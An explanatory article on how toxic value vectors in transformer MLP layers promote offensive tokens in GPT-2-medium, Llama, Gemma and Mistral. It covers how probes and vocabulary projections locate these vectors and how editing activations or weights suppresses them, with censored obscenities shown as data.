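# Toxic value vectors in transformer MLP layers and what suppressing them achieves

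## What is a value vector, and how does it make a toxic word more likely?

A language model computes a probability for every word that might come next in a text. Developers train these models on large amounts of web text, from which the models learn insults, slurs and obscenities. Researchers have traced part of the models' use of such language to components called value vectors. A value vector is a list of numbers, fixed once training ends, that one small unit of the model adds to the model's internal state whenever that unit is active. Adding a toxic value vector makes offensive words more probable.

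Much of the subject's terminology comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They worked out how a single value vector, which is a list of numbers, changes the probabilities of words. They then made GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, less toxic by turning up ten vectors that favour polite words. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for vectors that favour offensive words in GPT-2-medium, a mid-sized version of the same model, and in Meta's Llama-2-7b. One vector they found in GPT-2-medium belongs to neuron 770 of layer 19, and the tokens it favours most are sh\*t, a\*\*, cr\*p, f\*ck, c\*nt, garbage and trash.

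### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models split text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 in GPT-2-medium). This vector passes through a stack of layers (24 in GPT-2-medium), each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, and also called a feed-forward layer) then works on each token's vector separately.

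The attention part and the MLP layer each add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the starting vector plus everything the attention parts and MLP layers have added.

The model turns this final vector into probabilities using the output embedding, which contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's vector, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is high when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are all positive and sum to 1.

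### The MLP layer as a sum

An MLP layer consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2-medium. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly the neuron fires, and a value vector, which is what it adds to the residual stream when it does. Geva and three co-authors had proposed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by analogy with a memory that one searches by key. As a formula:

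MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP layer, kᵢ is the key vector of neuron i, vᵢ is its value vector, and n is the number of neurons. The dot in x · kᵢ stands for the dot product. The function f is a simple curve that turns most negative numbers into something near zero and leaves large positive numbers almost as they were. What comes out of it, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation, a single number. (The formula omits bias terms, which are constants that do not depend on the text.)

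The keys and values stay fixed after training, so only the activations change from one text to the next. A neuron can only add a multiple of its own value vector. GPT-2-medium has 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 value vectors, and it uses all of them for every token, most with an activation close to zero.

Geva and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to this sum as the size of its activation times the length of its value vector, on 2,000 examples from Wikipedia text. The ten largest contributors in each layer, 0.24% of its neurons, typically supplied around 5% of the total, and more than 10% in some layers. The rest came from thousands of small additions, which is a reason for some caution about any account in which one or two neurons produce a word.

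### From a vector to a more likely word

Since the layer only adds, the effect of one neuron on the scores separates cleanly from the rest. Write e(w) for the output-embedding vector of a token w. Before softmax divides by the total, the weight of w is exp(e(w) · x), where exp means "e to the power of". Now let one neuron add its activation m times its value vector v:

exp(e(w) · (x + m v)) = exp(e(w) · x) × exp(m × (e(w) · v))

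The result is the old weight multiplied by a new factor, which depends on two numbers. The dot product e(w) · v is the token's score under this vector, and it is the same for any text (Geva and colleagues call it the "static score"). The activation m depends on the text but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Neuron 770's value vector therefore gives sh\*t the same score in a recipe as in a quarrel, but the score has almost no effect in the recipe if the activation there stays near zero.

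The odds of token w against token u are the ratio of their weights, since the total cancels out. The neuron multiplies these odds by exp(m × (fixed score of w − fixed score of u)), so they change exponentially with the activation m.

Lee and colleagues gave GPT-2-medium the prompt "You are such a piece of", after which "work" and "trash" are both among the likely next tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole vocabulary consists of "work", "trash" and "art", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "trash" has a probability of about 0.24. Now suppose a neuron fires with an activation of 2, and its value vector has a fixed score of 1 for "trash" and 0 for the other two words. The neuron adds 2 × 1 to the score of "trash", raising it from 1 to 3 and its weight from 2.72 to 20.09. The new total is 28.47, so the probability of "trash"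 is now about 0.71. Its odds against the other words have risen by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The probability of "work" has dropped from 0.67 to 0.26, although its score has not changed. With an activation of 1, "trash" would have tied with "work" at 0.47.

A token's probability rises when its factor exceeds the average factor across the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities the tokens had before. Geva and colleagues and Lee and colleagues give a simpler rule, that a positive product of activation and fixed score raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it. This rule can fail because a token's probability also depends on the scores of the other tokens. For example, a vector with a fixed score of 1 for every token would change no probabilities.

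A value vector's vocabulary projection is the list of all tokens sorted by their fixed score under that vector. The obscenities listed for neuron 770 are the top of its projection. Other value vectors in GPT-2-medium have different kinds of words at the top. For neuron 771 of layer 12, these include "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense", which are insulting but not obscene. Lee and colleagues found these neurons with a toxicity probe, a simple classifier that separates toxic from non-toxic text.

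Applying the same multiplication to the residual stream at any layer gives provisional probabilities for the next token, a technique called the logit lens. Lee and colleagues used it on 295 prompts after which GPT-2-medium produces "sh\*t", and tracked that token's probability through the layers. The steepest increases all occurred at MLP layers. This shows that MLP layers do much of the promoting for one swear word in one model, but not how many neurons contribute.

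Geva and colleagues collected 1,579 cases in which an MLP layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 moved the eventual output token into first place and it stayed there. Among the ten strongest neurons in the layer, the one most favourable to that token gave it an average score of 8.5, enough to multiply its weight by about 4,900 if the formula is taken at face value. In another 1,996 cases, the leading token lost its place. The ten strongest neurons gave that token an average score of 0.1, so there was hardly any net downward push. Tokens mostly lose first place because other tokens gain, as happened to "work" in the example.

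### Gated MLPs and negative activations

Most open models newer than GPT-2 compute the activation differently. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLP layers that multiply two projections of the input together. They predicted missing text somewhat better than the usual design with the same number of parameters, though he had no theory of why. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a variant of this design called SwiGLU, and Gemma models use GeGLU.

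A gated neuron has one value vector, as in GPT-2, but two vectors on the input side, a gate vector g and an input vector u. Its activation is

m = f(g · x) × (u · x)

and the MLP layer is still the sum of activations times value vectors. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes the layers of Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 in exactly this form. Everything in the derivation above therefore carries over, since it never used the way in which m came about. In GPT-2 one can ask how well the residual stream matches a single key. In a gated model the gate can be shut while the other projection is large, and then the neuron adds next to nothing.

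Activations in GPT-2 can be slightly negative. The earliest transformers used a function for f that replaces every negative number with zero, but GPT-2 uses a smoother curve, GELU, which dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs and reaches its lowest value, about −0.17, at an input of about −0.75. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts a little of its value vector. In the three-word example, an activation of −0.17 would lower "trash" from 0.24 to 0.21. One such neuron has little effect, but there are many of them. When Lee and colleagues ran GPT-2-medium on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, most of its value vectors had a slightly negative average activation.

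Gated neurons can have strongly negative activations because the factor u · x does not pass through an activation function. If the gate projection is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation under SwiGLU is about −5.7, which divides the weight of a token with a fixed score of 1 by roughly 300. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another. They also note that reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged.

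In gated models such as Llama and Gemma, whether swear words appear at the top or bottom of a value vector's vocabulary projection is partly an accident of training. A vector with slurs at the bottom promotes them whenever its neuron's activation is negative, so someone who reads only the top of each list will miss it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) deals with this by counting every gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of the activation. Someone searching a gated model for toxic vectors has good reason to do the same.

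### What annotators saw in the vectors

Projecting any vector onto GPT-2's vocabulary ranks all 50,257 tokens, and a person looking for meaning in the top thirty will often find some. Geva and colleagues therefore tested whether the projections of real value vectors are more meaningful than those of random vectors. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with whole words as tokens. They sampled ten value vectors at random from each layer, 120 in GPT-2 and 160 in WikiLM.

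Graduate students in language processing then looked at the thirty highest-scoring tokens of each vector. They had to find patterns that covered at least four of the thirty, describe each one, and label it as semantic (mammals, say), syntactic (past-tense verbs) or, for WikiLM, names. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average. One GPT-2 vector with an obvious theme had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" at the top. For comparison, the researchers also collected annotations of random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

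In GPT-2, the annotators linked 37% of the top tokens of real value vectors to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, the shares were 55.1% and 22.7%. The gap was proportionally wider for semantic patterns alone, which accounted for 24.9% of the top tokens of real vectors in GPT-2 and 4% for random ones. The output of a whole MLP layer was much harder to interpret than its individual value vectors. Leaving aside stopwords and punctuation, only 11.8% of the top tokens of GPT-2's whole-layer outputs belonged to a concept, which is a good reason to analyze the value vectors separately.

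Some 63% of the top tokens under real GPT-2 vectors fitted no pattern, and part of the 37% that did must reflect the kind of pattern people also find in noise. Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low, because annotators saw the tokens out of context, many tokens were fragments or rare words, and some patterns require knowledge the annotators may not have had. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show how much these factors lowered the figures. A vector whose top tokens are nearly all swear words has a much clearer pattern than the average vector. The study examined only the value vectors, not which texts make a neuron fire, and the researchers allow that combinations of vectors may carry meanings that no single vector has.

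Work since then has moved in favour of single neurons, with limits. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) places them close to the learned dictionaries of features that had become the standard tool. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with transcoders, which are trained, sparser stand-ins for an MLP layer. At their highest activations, the neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features. Over the full range of activations they were clearly less interpretable, because the same neuron responds to several unrelated things when it fires weakly. In a test with 1,500 fixed word pairs, the best transcoder feature fired on the pair in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. A single neuron may capture a broad theme such as profanity, but probably not a particular phrase.

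### Layer normalization and early layers

The derivation above left out the layer normalization that GPT-2 applies to the residual stream before it scores the tokens. This step subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and then rescales each entry. Because of the division, the effect of each contribution depends on all the others. In the three-word example, a spread of 2 would halve all the scores, and the neuron would multiply the odds of "trash" by 2.7 instead of 7.4.

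Geva and colleagues checked whether normalization disturbs the vocabulary projection. They compared the top thirty tokens of each GPT-2 value vector with and without normalization, and found an average overlap of 64.5%, against about 0% with random vectors. They counted shared tokens as a fraction of all tokens in either list, so 64.5% means that about 23 or 24 of the thirty stay the same. The theme of a vector therefore mostly survives, but the check does not measure how strongly the vector promotes those tokens.

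The error there can be large. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the correct token's score with the usual estimate, which treats the spread as a constant. On average, the estimate was off by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a version of the model retrained to run without layer normalization, the discrepancy was zero. They measured attention heads rather than MLP neurons, so the figure does not transfer directly, but the same arithmetic causes the error in both. They also examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2-medium. The long value vectors of these neurons shift all tokens about equally, so projecting them onto the vocabulary shows nothing of interest. Removing the neurons' variation still made the model's predictions worse,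 but this effect vanished in the retrained model without layer normalization, so a neuron can matter by changing the spread.

A value vector's depth also limits what its vocabulary projection can show. The projection describes only the direct path to the output, but many later layers still process what an early vector adds, and some may respond to it or cancel it. Tests of the logit lens on whole residual streams suggest that even the direct path is poorly described in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the lens's top guesses there are mostly tokens from outside the thousand most frequent, about what one would expect if the ranking were close to arbitrary. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top guess is often the input token in more than half of the layers. The seven toxic value vectors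 that Lee and colleagues list for GPT-2-medium all lie in layers 12 to 19 of 24, beyond the region where the problem is worst, though later layers still act on what these vectors add.

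## How are toxic value vectors found?

Researchers mostly automate the search for toxic value vectors. Geva and colleagues' annotators needed 8.5 minutes per vector, and at that rate one person would take almost 14,000 hours to read all the value vectors of GPT-2-medium. Some researchers project the vectors onto the vocabulary and look for offensive words among the top tokens. Others train a toxicity probe and keep the vectors that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. Both approaches select vectors only by what they write into the residual stream, unlike methods that pick neurons by how strongly they fire on toxic text.

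### Reading the top tokens

Geva and colleagues found harmless value vectors by searching the top thirty tokens of each vector for words such as "safe" and "peace", then choosing ten vectors whose lists made sense as a whole. This took less than five minutes. For one of the ten, neuron 1891 of layer 19, the top tokens are almost all spellings of "thanks" and "thank", followed by "congratulations". Searching for swear words instead would find toxic vectors just as quickly.

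They also tried selecting vectors automatically. They joined each vector's thirty tokens into one text, scored it with Google's Perspective API, a classifier that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and drew ten vectors at random from those below 0.1. GPT-2 was much less polite with these turned up than with the hand-picked ones turned up. This is not surprising, since a low score only rules out offensive tokens, and most vectors have none. A high score would be better evidence that a vector is toxic, although the classifier is meant for comments, not strings of unrelated word fragments.

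Checking a vector's top tokens against a fixed word list takes even less work. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) scores a vector by the fraction of its top tokens that appear on a published list of bad words, so a vector with four listed words among its top ten scores 0.4. The paper applies the score to directions extracted from whole layers, but it works for any vector. The score is reproducible, but it can miss insults that aren't on the list. A list of obscenities probably doesn't include "delusional" or "hypocritical", so neuron 771 of layer 12, whose top tokens are insults of that kind, could score zero.

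A language model can classify such words by their meaning. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find toxic value vectors in GPT-2-medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. A vector counted as toxic if GPT-4o classified any of its top ten tokens as toxic, a category that included curse words, slurs and sexual content.

### Training a toxicity probe

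Lee and colleagues started with 561,808 comments from the Jigsaw toxic comment classification challenge, which people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They ran each comment through GPT-2-medium and averaged the last layer's residual stream over all the tokens to get a single vector x̄ per comment.

They then trained a linear classifier on these averages. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, whose author list includes Lee, it has the form

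P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x̄ + b)))

where w is a list of 1,024 weights and b is a constant. A large positive dot product w · x̄ gives a probability near 1, and a large negative one a probability near 0. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Lee and colleagues used 90% of the comments for training and the remaining 56,000 or so for validation, where the probe classified 94% correctly. That figure is hard to interpret without the share of toxic comments. If nine in ten were harmless, a classifier that called everything harmless would already reach 90%.

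The classifier is trained for its weights w, which have the same length as the residual stream and can be treated as a direction in it. Projecting w onto GPT-2-medium's vocabulary puts c\*nt, f\*ck, a\*\*hole, d\*ck, wh\*re and "holes" at the top, even though the training labels applied to whole comments and did not mark which words were offensive.

### Ranking the value vectors by similarity

The residual stream in the last layer is a sum, so w · x̄ is a sum too. Each neuron in the layers before it contributes its average activation on the comment times v · w, where v is its value vector. A neuron with a positive v · w therefore raises the toxicity score whenever its activation is positive. Lee and colleagues compared all 98,304 value vectors with w, using cosine similarity:

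cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

Here |v| is the length of v. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They kept the 128 vectors with the highest similarity (0.13% of the total) and report that other cutoffs gave similar results.

Cosine similarity leaves out a value vector's length and its neuron's activation, which both affect how much the neuron contributes. A long vector can add more toxicity than a short one that points more exactly along w. Yang and colleagues took the 100 neurons in GPT-2-medium whose value vectors are most similar to their probe and averaged their activations over prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Most averages were slightly negative, so most of these neurons pushed slightly away from the toxic direction on average. They may still fire strongly on a few tokens,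 which an average would hide.

Ranking value vectors by their similarity to w produces a top 128 even in a model with no toxic vectors. If GPT-2-medium's value vectors pointed in random directions, their similarities to w would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the 128th highest would still be about 0.09. A high rank by itself is therefore weak evidence that a vector is toxic, and the similarity values would be more informative.

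Better evidence for the ranking comes from amplifying the neurons it selects. Duan and colleagues multiplied by ten the activations of the GPT-2-medium neurons most similar to the probe while the model generated text. Toxicity rose quickly as they included more neurons, and fell when they amplified the least similar ones instead. The chosen vectors can therefore make the model more toxic, but the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute at their normal activations.

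### What the closest vectors write

The table below gives the top tokens of the vectors Lee and colleagues list for GPT-2-medium and, in an appendix, for Llama-2-7b. The first four GPT-2-medium neurons are the four most similar to the probe.

| Model | Vector | Top tokens | Kind of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | layer 19, neuron 770 | sh\*t, a\*\*, cr\*p, f\*ck, c\*nt, garbage, trash | obscenities |
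| GPT-2-medium | layer 12, neuron 771 | delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense | contempt |
| GPT-2-medium | layer 18, neuron 2669 | degener, whining, idiots, stupid, smug | insults |
| GPT-2-medium | layer 13, neuron 668 | losers, filthy, disgr, gad, feces, apes, thous | disgust, dehumanizing words |
| GPT-2-medium | layer 16, neuron 255 | disgrace, shameful, coward, unacceptable | moral condemnation |
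| GPT-2-medium | layer 12, neuron 882 | f\*ck, sh\*t, piss, hilar, stupidity, poop | obscenities, mockery |
| GPT-2-medium | layer 19, neuron 1438 | c\*m, c\*ck, orgasm, missionary, anal | sexual terms |
| Llama-2-7b | toxicity probe | hole, a\*\*, arse, onderwerp, bast, \*$, face, D\*ck | mostly obscenities |
| Llama-2-7b | layer 19, neuron 5447 | hell, a\*\*, bast, dam, balls, eff, sod, f | swear words, often cut short |
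| Llama-2-7b | layer 24, neuron 10272 | a\*\*, d, dou, d\*ck, pen, c\*ck, j | sexual obscenities |
| Llama-2-7b | layer 15, neuron 6591 | org, sex, anal, lub, sexual, nak, XXX | sexual terms |

Lee and colleagues suggest that each vector represents a dimension of toxicity or a context in which toxic text appears in the training data. The lists fit this fairly well. The words for neuron 770 would fit a shouting match, and those for neuron 255 a political column. But "disgrace", "shameful" and "unacceptable" are also ordinary words in criticism, so a model that lost them would be worse at writing a harsh but fair review.

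How easily the listed tokens can be interpreted depends heavily on how the model splits text. Llama-2 breaks many offensive words into pieces, and often only the first piece appears in the list. For example, "bast" is presumably the start of "bastard", "org" of "orgasm" and "nak" of "naked". On their own, "org", "pen" and "d" are harmless, so a word list would miss them. A human reader or a language model is more likely to recognise them, but only because of the neighbouring tokens.

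### Splitting the set into directions

A set of 128 vectors with overlapping themes invites a summary. Lee and colleagues stacked the vectors into a table of 128 rows and 1,024 columns and applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in such a table. The first direction d₁ is the one of length 1 that makes

(v₁ · d)² + (v₂ · d)² + … + (v₁₂₈ · d)²

as large as possible. The second direction does the same among all directions perpendicular to d₁, the third among those perpendicular to both, and so on. Long vectors have more weight in this sum than short ones. The squares also mean that d and −d fit equally well, so someone has to choose the sign, usually by checking which end of the vocabulary projection has the swear words.

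In GPT-2-medium, the top tokens for the first direction include a\*\*, "losers", d\*ck, s\*ck and sh\*t. Those for the second include "sexually", "intercourse" and "nude", and those for the third include "sex", "breasts" and "girlfriends". Lee and colleagues note that the third direction is noticeably gendered, which they attribute to the dataset and the model. They regard the directions as a basis for the space in which the model represents toxicity.

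That claim goes further than the evidence, because they selected all 128 vectors for pointing along w, so the vectors were bound to share some direction. They also do not report how much of the set each direction accounts for. In Llama-2-7b, six of the seven tokens they list for the first direction also appear in the list for neuron 5447. One value vector, or a few very similar ones, probably dominates that direction. If so, the decomposition adds little to what was already known from the neuron.

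Yang and colleagues repeated the decomposition on GPT-2-medium with their own probe, again using 128 vectors, and found that adding more did not expand the space much. As before, their first direction has obscenities at the top and their third has sexual words, but their second has "d\*mned", "cr\*p", "stupid" and "idiots" where Lee and colleagues found more sexual vocabulary. The broad themes stayed the same with a new probe, but individual directions evidently can change, so it would be risky to treat "the second toxic direction" as a fixed part of the model.

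### How many toxic vectors does a model have?

Yang and colleagues also ranked the value vectors of all four models by similarity to a probe. They doubled the cutoff to 256 because three of the models are larger than GPT-2-medium, and found similar results with 128. Selecting vectors by reading tokens gave them far smaller sets. The shares below are calculated from each model's total number of value vectors, which is its number of layers times its neurons per layer (32 × 14,336 = 458,752 for Llama-3.1-8B).

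| Model | Value vectors | Toxic by top tokens | Share of all vectors | Share taken by the 256 closest to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 98,304 | 59 | 0.060% | 0.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 7 | 0.0015% | 0.056% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 239,616 | 3 | 0.0013% | 0.11% |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 14 | 0.0031% | 0.056% |

They write that toxic neurons make up fewer than 0.05% of all MLP neurons. This is true of the token-based counts in the three newer models, but not of the 59 vectors in GPT-2-medium or the sets of 256 in any model.

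The token-based counts are probably not totals for the whole model either, because Yang and colleagues most likely had GPT-4o judge only the 256 vectors that the probe ranking had already picked out. They describe the token-based set as a smaller subset, and every example they print is among the 50 vectors most similar to the probe. The counts also look too low to cover the whole model. If only 50 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were offensive enough for GPT-4o to flag, a random list of ten tokens would contain one of them about 1% of the time. That comes to almost a thousand vectors in GPT-2-medium, far more than the 59 counted. If GPT-4o judged only the 256 vectors, the 7 for Llama-3.1-8B means that 7 of its 256 most probe-like vectors have an offensive word among their top tokens, and there may be many more elsewhere.

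Most of the vectors closest to the probe have no toxic token in their top ten, whichever way they are counted. Of the 256 closest vectors, at most 59 (23%) have one in GPT-2-medium and at most 3 (1.2%) in Gemma-2-2B. The three Gemma vectors rank 1st, 10th and 22nd, so those ranked 2nd to 9th have no offensive word among their top ten tokens, though they are among the closest to the probe in the whole model. These vectors may affect toxicity in ways that a list of tokens doesn't capture, or they may share something with the probe that is unrelated to toxicity. The ranking and the token lists are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

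The cutoff of 256 value vectors has no principled basis, and it covers nearly five times as large a share of the vectors in GPT-2-medium as in Llama-3.1-8B. Applying Lee and colleagues' original share of 0.13% to Llama-3.1-8B would give a set of about 600. The requirement of at least one toxic token in the top ten is just as arbitrary, and checking the top thirty could only raise the count or leave it unchanged. Comparisons between models therefore mean little unless the method is the same, and even then a difference such as 59 against 3 may partly reflect how the two models' tokenizers split words.

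### Vectors with more than one use

Labelling each vector as either toxic or not works only if each neuron has a single role. Yang and colleagues object to this assumption, and their examples support the objection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top tokens for neuron 13797 of layer 18 include "Shoot", "oh", "sh\*t", "cr\*p", "swore" and "allocator". It looks like a neuron for mild exclamations, plus a programming term. Neuron 2597 of layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B is labelled toxic, and its top tokens include "yes", "ridiculous", "absurd" and "ludicrous". In Mistral-7B, the top tokens for neuron 11281 of layer 14 include "sexual", "sex", "girls", "women", "dating" and "porn". Silencing that neuron to remove pornography might also impair conversations about dating.

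Yang and colleagues also compared GPT-2-medium's value vectors with the three directions from their decomposition. They found that 74.7% of the vectors point along at least one direction and against at least one other, and concluded that a vector can be toxic in one sense and anti-toxic in another. This may well be true of some vectors, but the percentage is not evidence for it. If an independent coin toss decided each vector's sign on each direction, all three signs would agree in 2 cases out of 8, and 75% of the vectors would have mixed signs. The result is almost exactly what we would expect if most value vectors had nothing to do with toxicity, which is plausible for a set that includes every neuron in the model. The percentage among the 128 vectors closest to the probe would be more informative.

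### Probes trained on the last layer

Lee et al. and Yang et al. trained their probes on the last layer and then compared them with value vectors from every layer. Like the vocabulary projection, this comparison covers only the direct path to the output. A neuron in layer 3 could make swearing more likely by activating later neurons, even though its own value vector is unrelated to w, and the ranking would miss it.

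The probe can find toxic vectors in early layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector most similar to the probe is in layer 4 of 26, and its top tokens include "idiot", "bastard" and "moron". However, the direction that best separates toxic from harmless text seems to change with depth. Duan and colleagues fed GPT-2-medium pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, took the difference between the MLP outputs at each layer, and extracted the main direction of these differences. The top tokens for that direction include obscenities in layers 4, 12 and 14, words like "Painter", "proper" and "court" in layers 1 and 2, and single letters, punctuation and "the" in layer 24.

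Duan and colleagues conclude that the layers differ in their capacity to capture toxic features. The poor results in the earliest layers may come from the vocabulary projection, which is unreliable there. That explanation is less plausible for layer 24, right before the output. The direction comes from MLP outputs, while the probes use the whole residual stream, so the result does not contradict the probes' mostly offensive top tokens. But it does make the last layer seem an odd place to define toxicity for the whole model. Training a separate probe at every layer would test how much the ranking depends on this choice, with little extra compute.

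A probe can also classify well without having weights that read as toxic. Yang and colleagues' probes have these accuracies and top tokens:

| Model | Accuracy | Top tokens of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 95.6% | f\*ck, c\*nt, a\*\*hole, holes, d\*ck, wh\*re |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | en, kommen, F\*CK, iyah, f\*ck, dirty |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1% | rungsseite, fu\*k, Fu\*king, SH\*T, a\*\*hole |
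| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | sh\*t, f\*ck, assh, bullsh\*t, f\*cked, a\*\*hole |

Half of the top tokens for the Llama-3.1 probe have no obvious connection with toxicity ("kommen" is German for "come"), yet this probe is more accurate than Mistral's, whose top tokens are all obscene. A classifier can use any difference between toxic and harmless comments, such as style or topic, and its weights w will include those differences. Value vectors that match the stylistic part of w then rank higher. Subtracting the probe direction still lowered toxicity in all four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, so the direction is useful, though it also captures other differences. The vector closest to the Llama-3.1 probe, neuron 14065 of layer 25, still has sh\*t, cr\*p, "rubbish" and "garbage" among its top tokens.

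### Toxic in reverse

Both the ranking and the token lists miss vectors that promote toxic words through negative activations. Duan and colleagues listed the tokens at both ends of several vectors' projections in GPT-2-medium. Neuron 770 of layer 19 has only meaningless fragments at the bottom, such as "anwhile" and "owship". Neuron 1307 of layer 11 has meaningless fragments at the top and "damn", "kidding", "freaking" and "darn" at the bottom. Yang and colleagues also found neuron 1307 when they looked for anti-toxic value vectors, the ones that point most directly away from the probe.

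This oversight matters less in GPT-2-medium because, although about 87% of the neurons have a negative average activation, that average is only slightly negative. In the gated models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, roughly half of the neurons have a negative average activation, but activations can be strongly negative. Neuron 14671 of layer 25 in Llama-3.1-8B is not one of the seven, even though f\*ck, f\*cked, f\*cking and sh\*t are at the bottom of its projection, a clearer theme than that of several vectors that count as toxic.

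The counts for the three gated models are therefore too low. If the reversed vectors are about as common as the others, though, adding them would still leave the counts well below GPT-2-medium's 59. A better search would rank the vectors by absolute similarity, read both ends of each projection, and check which sign the activation takes when the model is about to swear.

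## In what ways can a toxic value vector be suppressed?

A neuron adds its activation m times its value vector v to the residual stream x. Researchers can weaken a toxic value vector by changing the neuron's activation, editing the vector in the model's weights, or subtracting from the residual stream. All three edits can make toxic words less likely, but their effects differ on text where the neuron barely fires.

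### Changing the activation

Most of the edits that researchers have made to activations have the form

m′ = s × m + c

with a fixed factor s and a fixed constant c. The neuron then adds s m v + c v instead of m v. In the last column of the table, the bias is a constant vector that an MLP layer adds for every token.

| Operation | Factor s | Constant c | The neuron now adds | The same edit in the weights |
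|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling down | between 0 and 1 | 0 | s m v | multiply v by s |
| Silencing | 0 | 0 | nothing | set v to zero |
| Negative offset | 1 | a negative number γ | m v + γ v | add γ v to the layer's bias |
| Patching | 0 | the activation in another version of the model | c v | set v to zero, add c v to the bias |
| Raising a harmless vector | 0 | a high value, such as 3 | 3 v | set v to zero, add 3 v to the bias |

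Scaling down a neuron's activation weakens the neuron, but the activation still varies with the text. The scaling factor can differ between neurons, and one approach sets it according to how well each neuron's activation separates toxic from harmless text. Yang and colleagues changed roughly half of a model's activations by only 1%, up or down depending on the neuron.

Another way to lower a neuron's activation is to add a negative offset to it. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested offsets on mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters and 196,608 MLP neurons. They took the 100 value vectors closest to a toxicity probe and kept the 36 whose neurons had a positive average activation while the model continued toxic English prompts. They then added the same number γ to all 36 activations on every token, and negative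 values of γ lowered toxicity. In a smaller test, an offset of +5 on four neurons associated with sexual vocabulary turned continuations of "I want to" obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

Since (m + γ) v = m v + γ v, an offset adds the same vector γ v for every token, whether or not the neuron fires. It can also produce activations that the neuron could never reach on its own. mGPT uses GELU, which never goes below about −0.17, so an offset of −5 on a neuron with activation near zero moves it far outside the range that occurred in training.

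Patching replaces a neuron's activation with a value taken from a second version of the model. Yang and colleagues used a version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They averaged each neuron's activation in the DPO model over 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt, then put that mean into the original model. This tests how much of DPO's effect comes from the chosen neurons. Because the replacement is an average, the neuron's activation no longer varies with the text. Silencing is the special case in which the replacement is zero.

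Geva and colleagues left the toxic vectors unchanged and set the activations of their ten harmless vectors to 3, a high value for GPT-2. They expected this to reduce toxicity because MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens. In the earlier three-word example, "work", "trash" and "art" have weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Adding 2 to the score of "art" raises its weight to 7.39, and the probability of "trash" falls from 0.24 to 0.16. But the odds of "trash" against "work" stay the same, because the edit changed neither score. The method therefore reduces toxicity only to the extent that the harmless words can plausibly replace the toxic word.

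### Rewriting the value vector

Setting a value vector to zero in the weights has the same effect as silencing its neuron on every input. The neuron contributes its activation m times its value vector v, so its contribution is zero if either is zero. The rest of the model depends on the neuron only through this contribution, so the output is identical in both cases. This also holds for any number of neurons at once, and multiplying v by a factor s is equivalent to multiplying m by s.

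Zeroing a neuron's key vector in GPT-2 leaves its activation at f(b) on every text, where f is the activation function and b is the neuron's input bias. This value is usually small but not zero, so the value vector is not fully suppressed.

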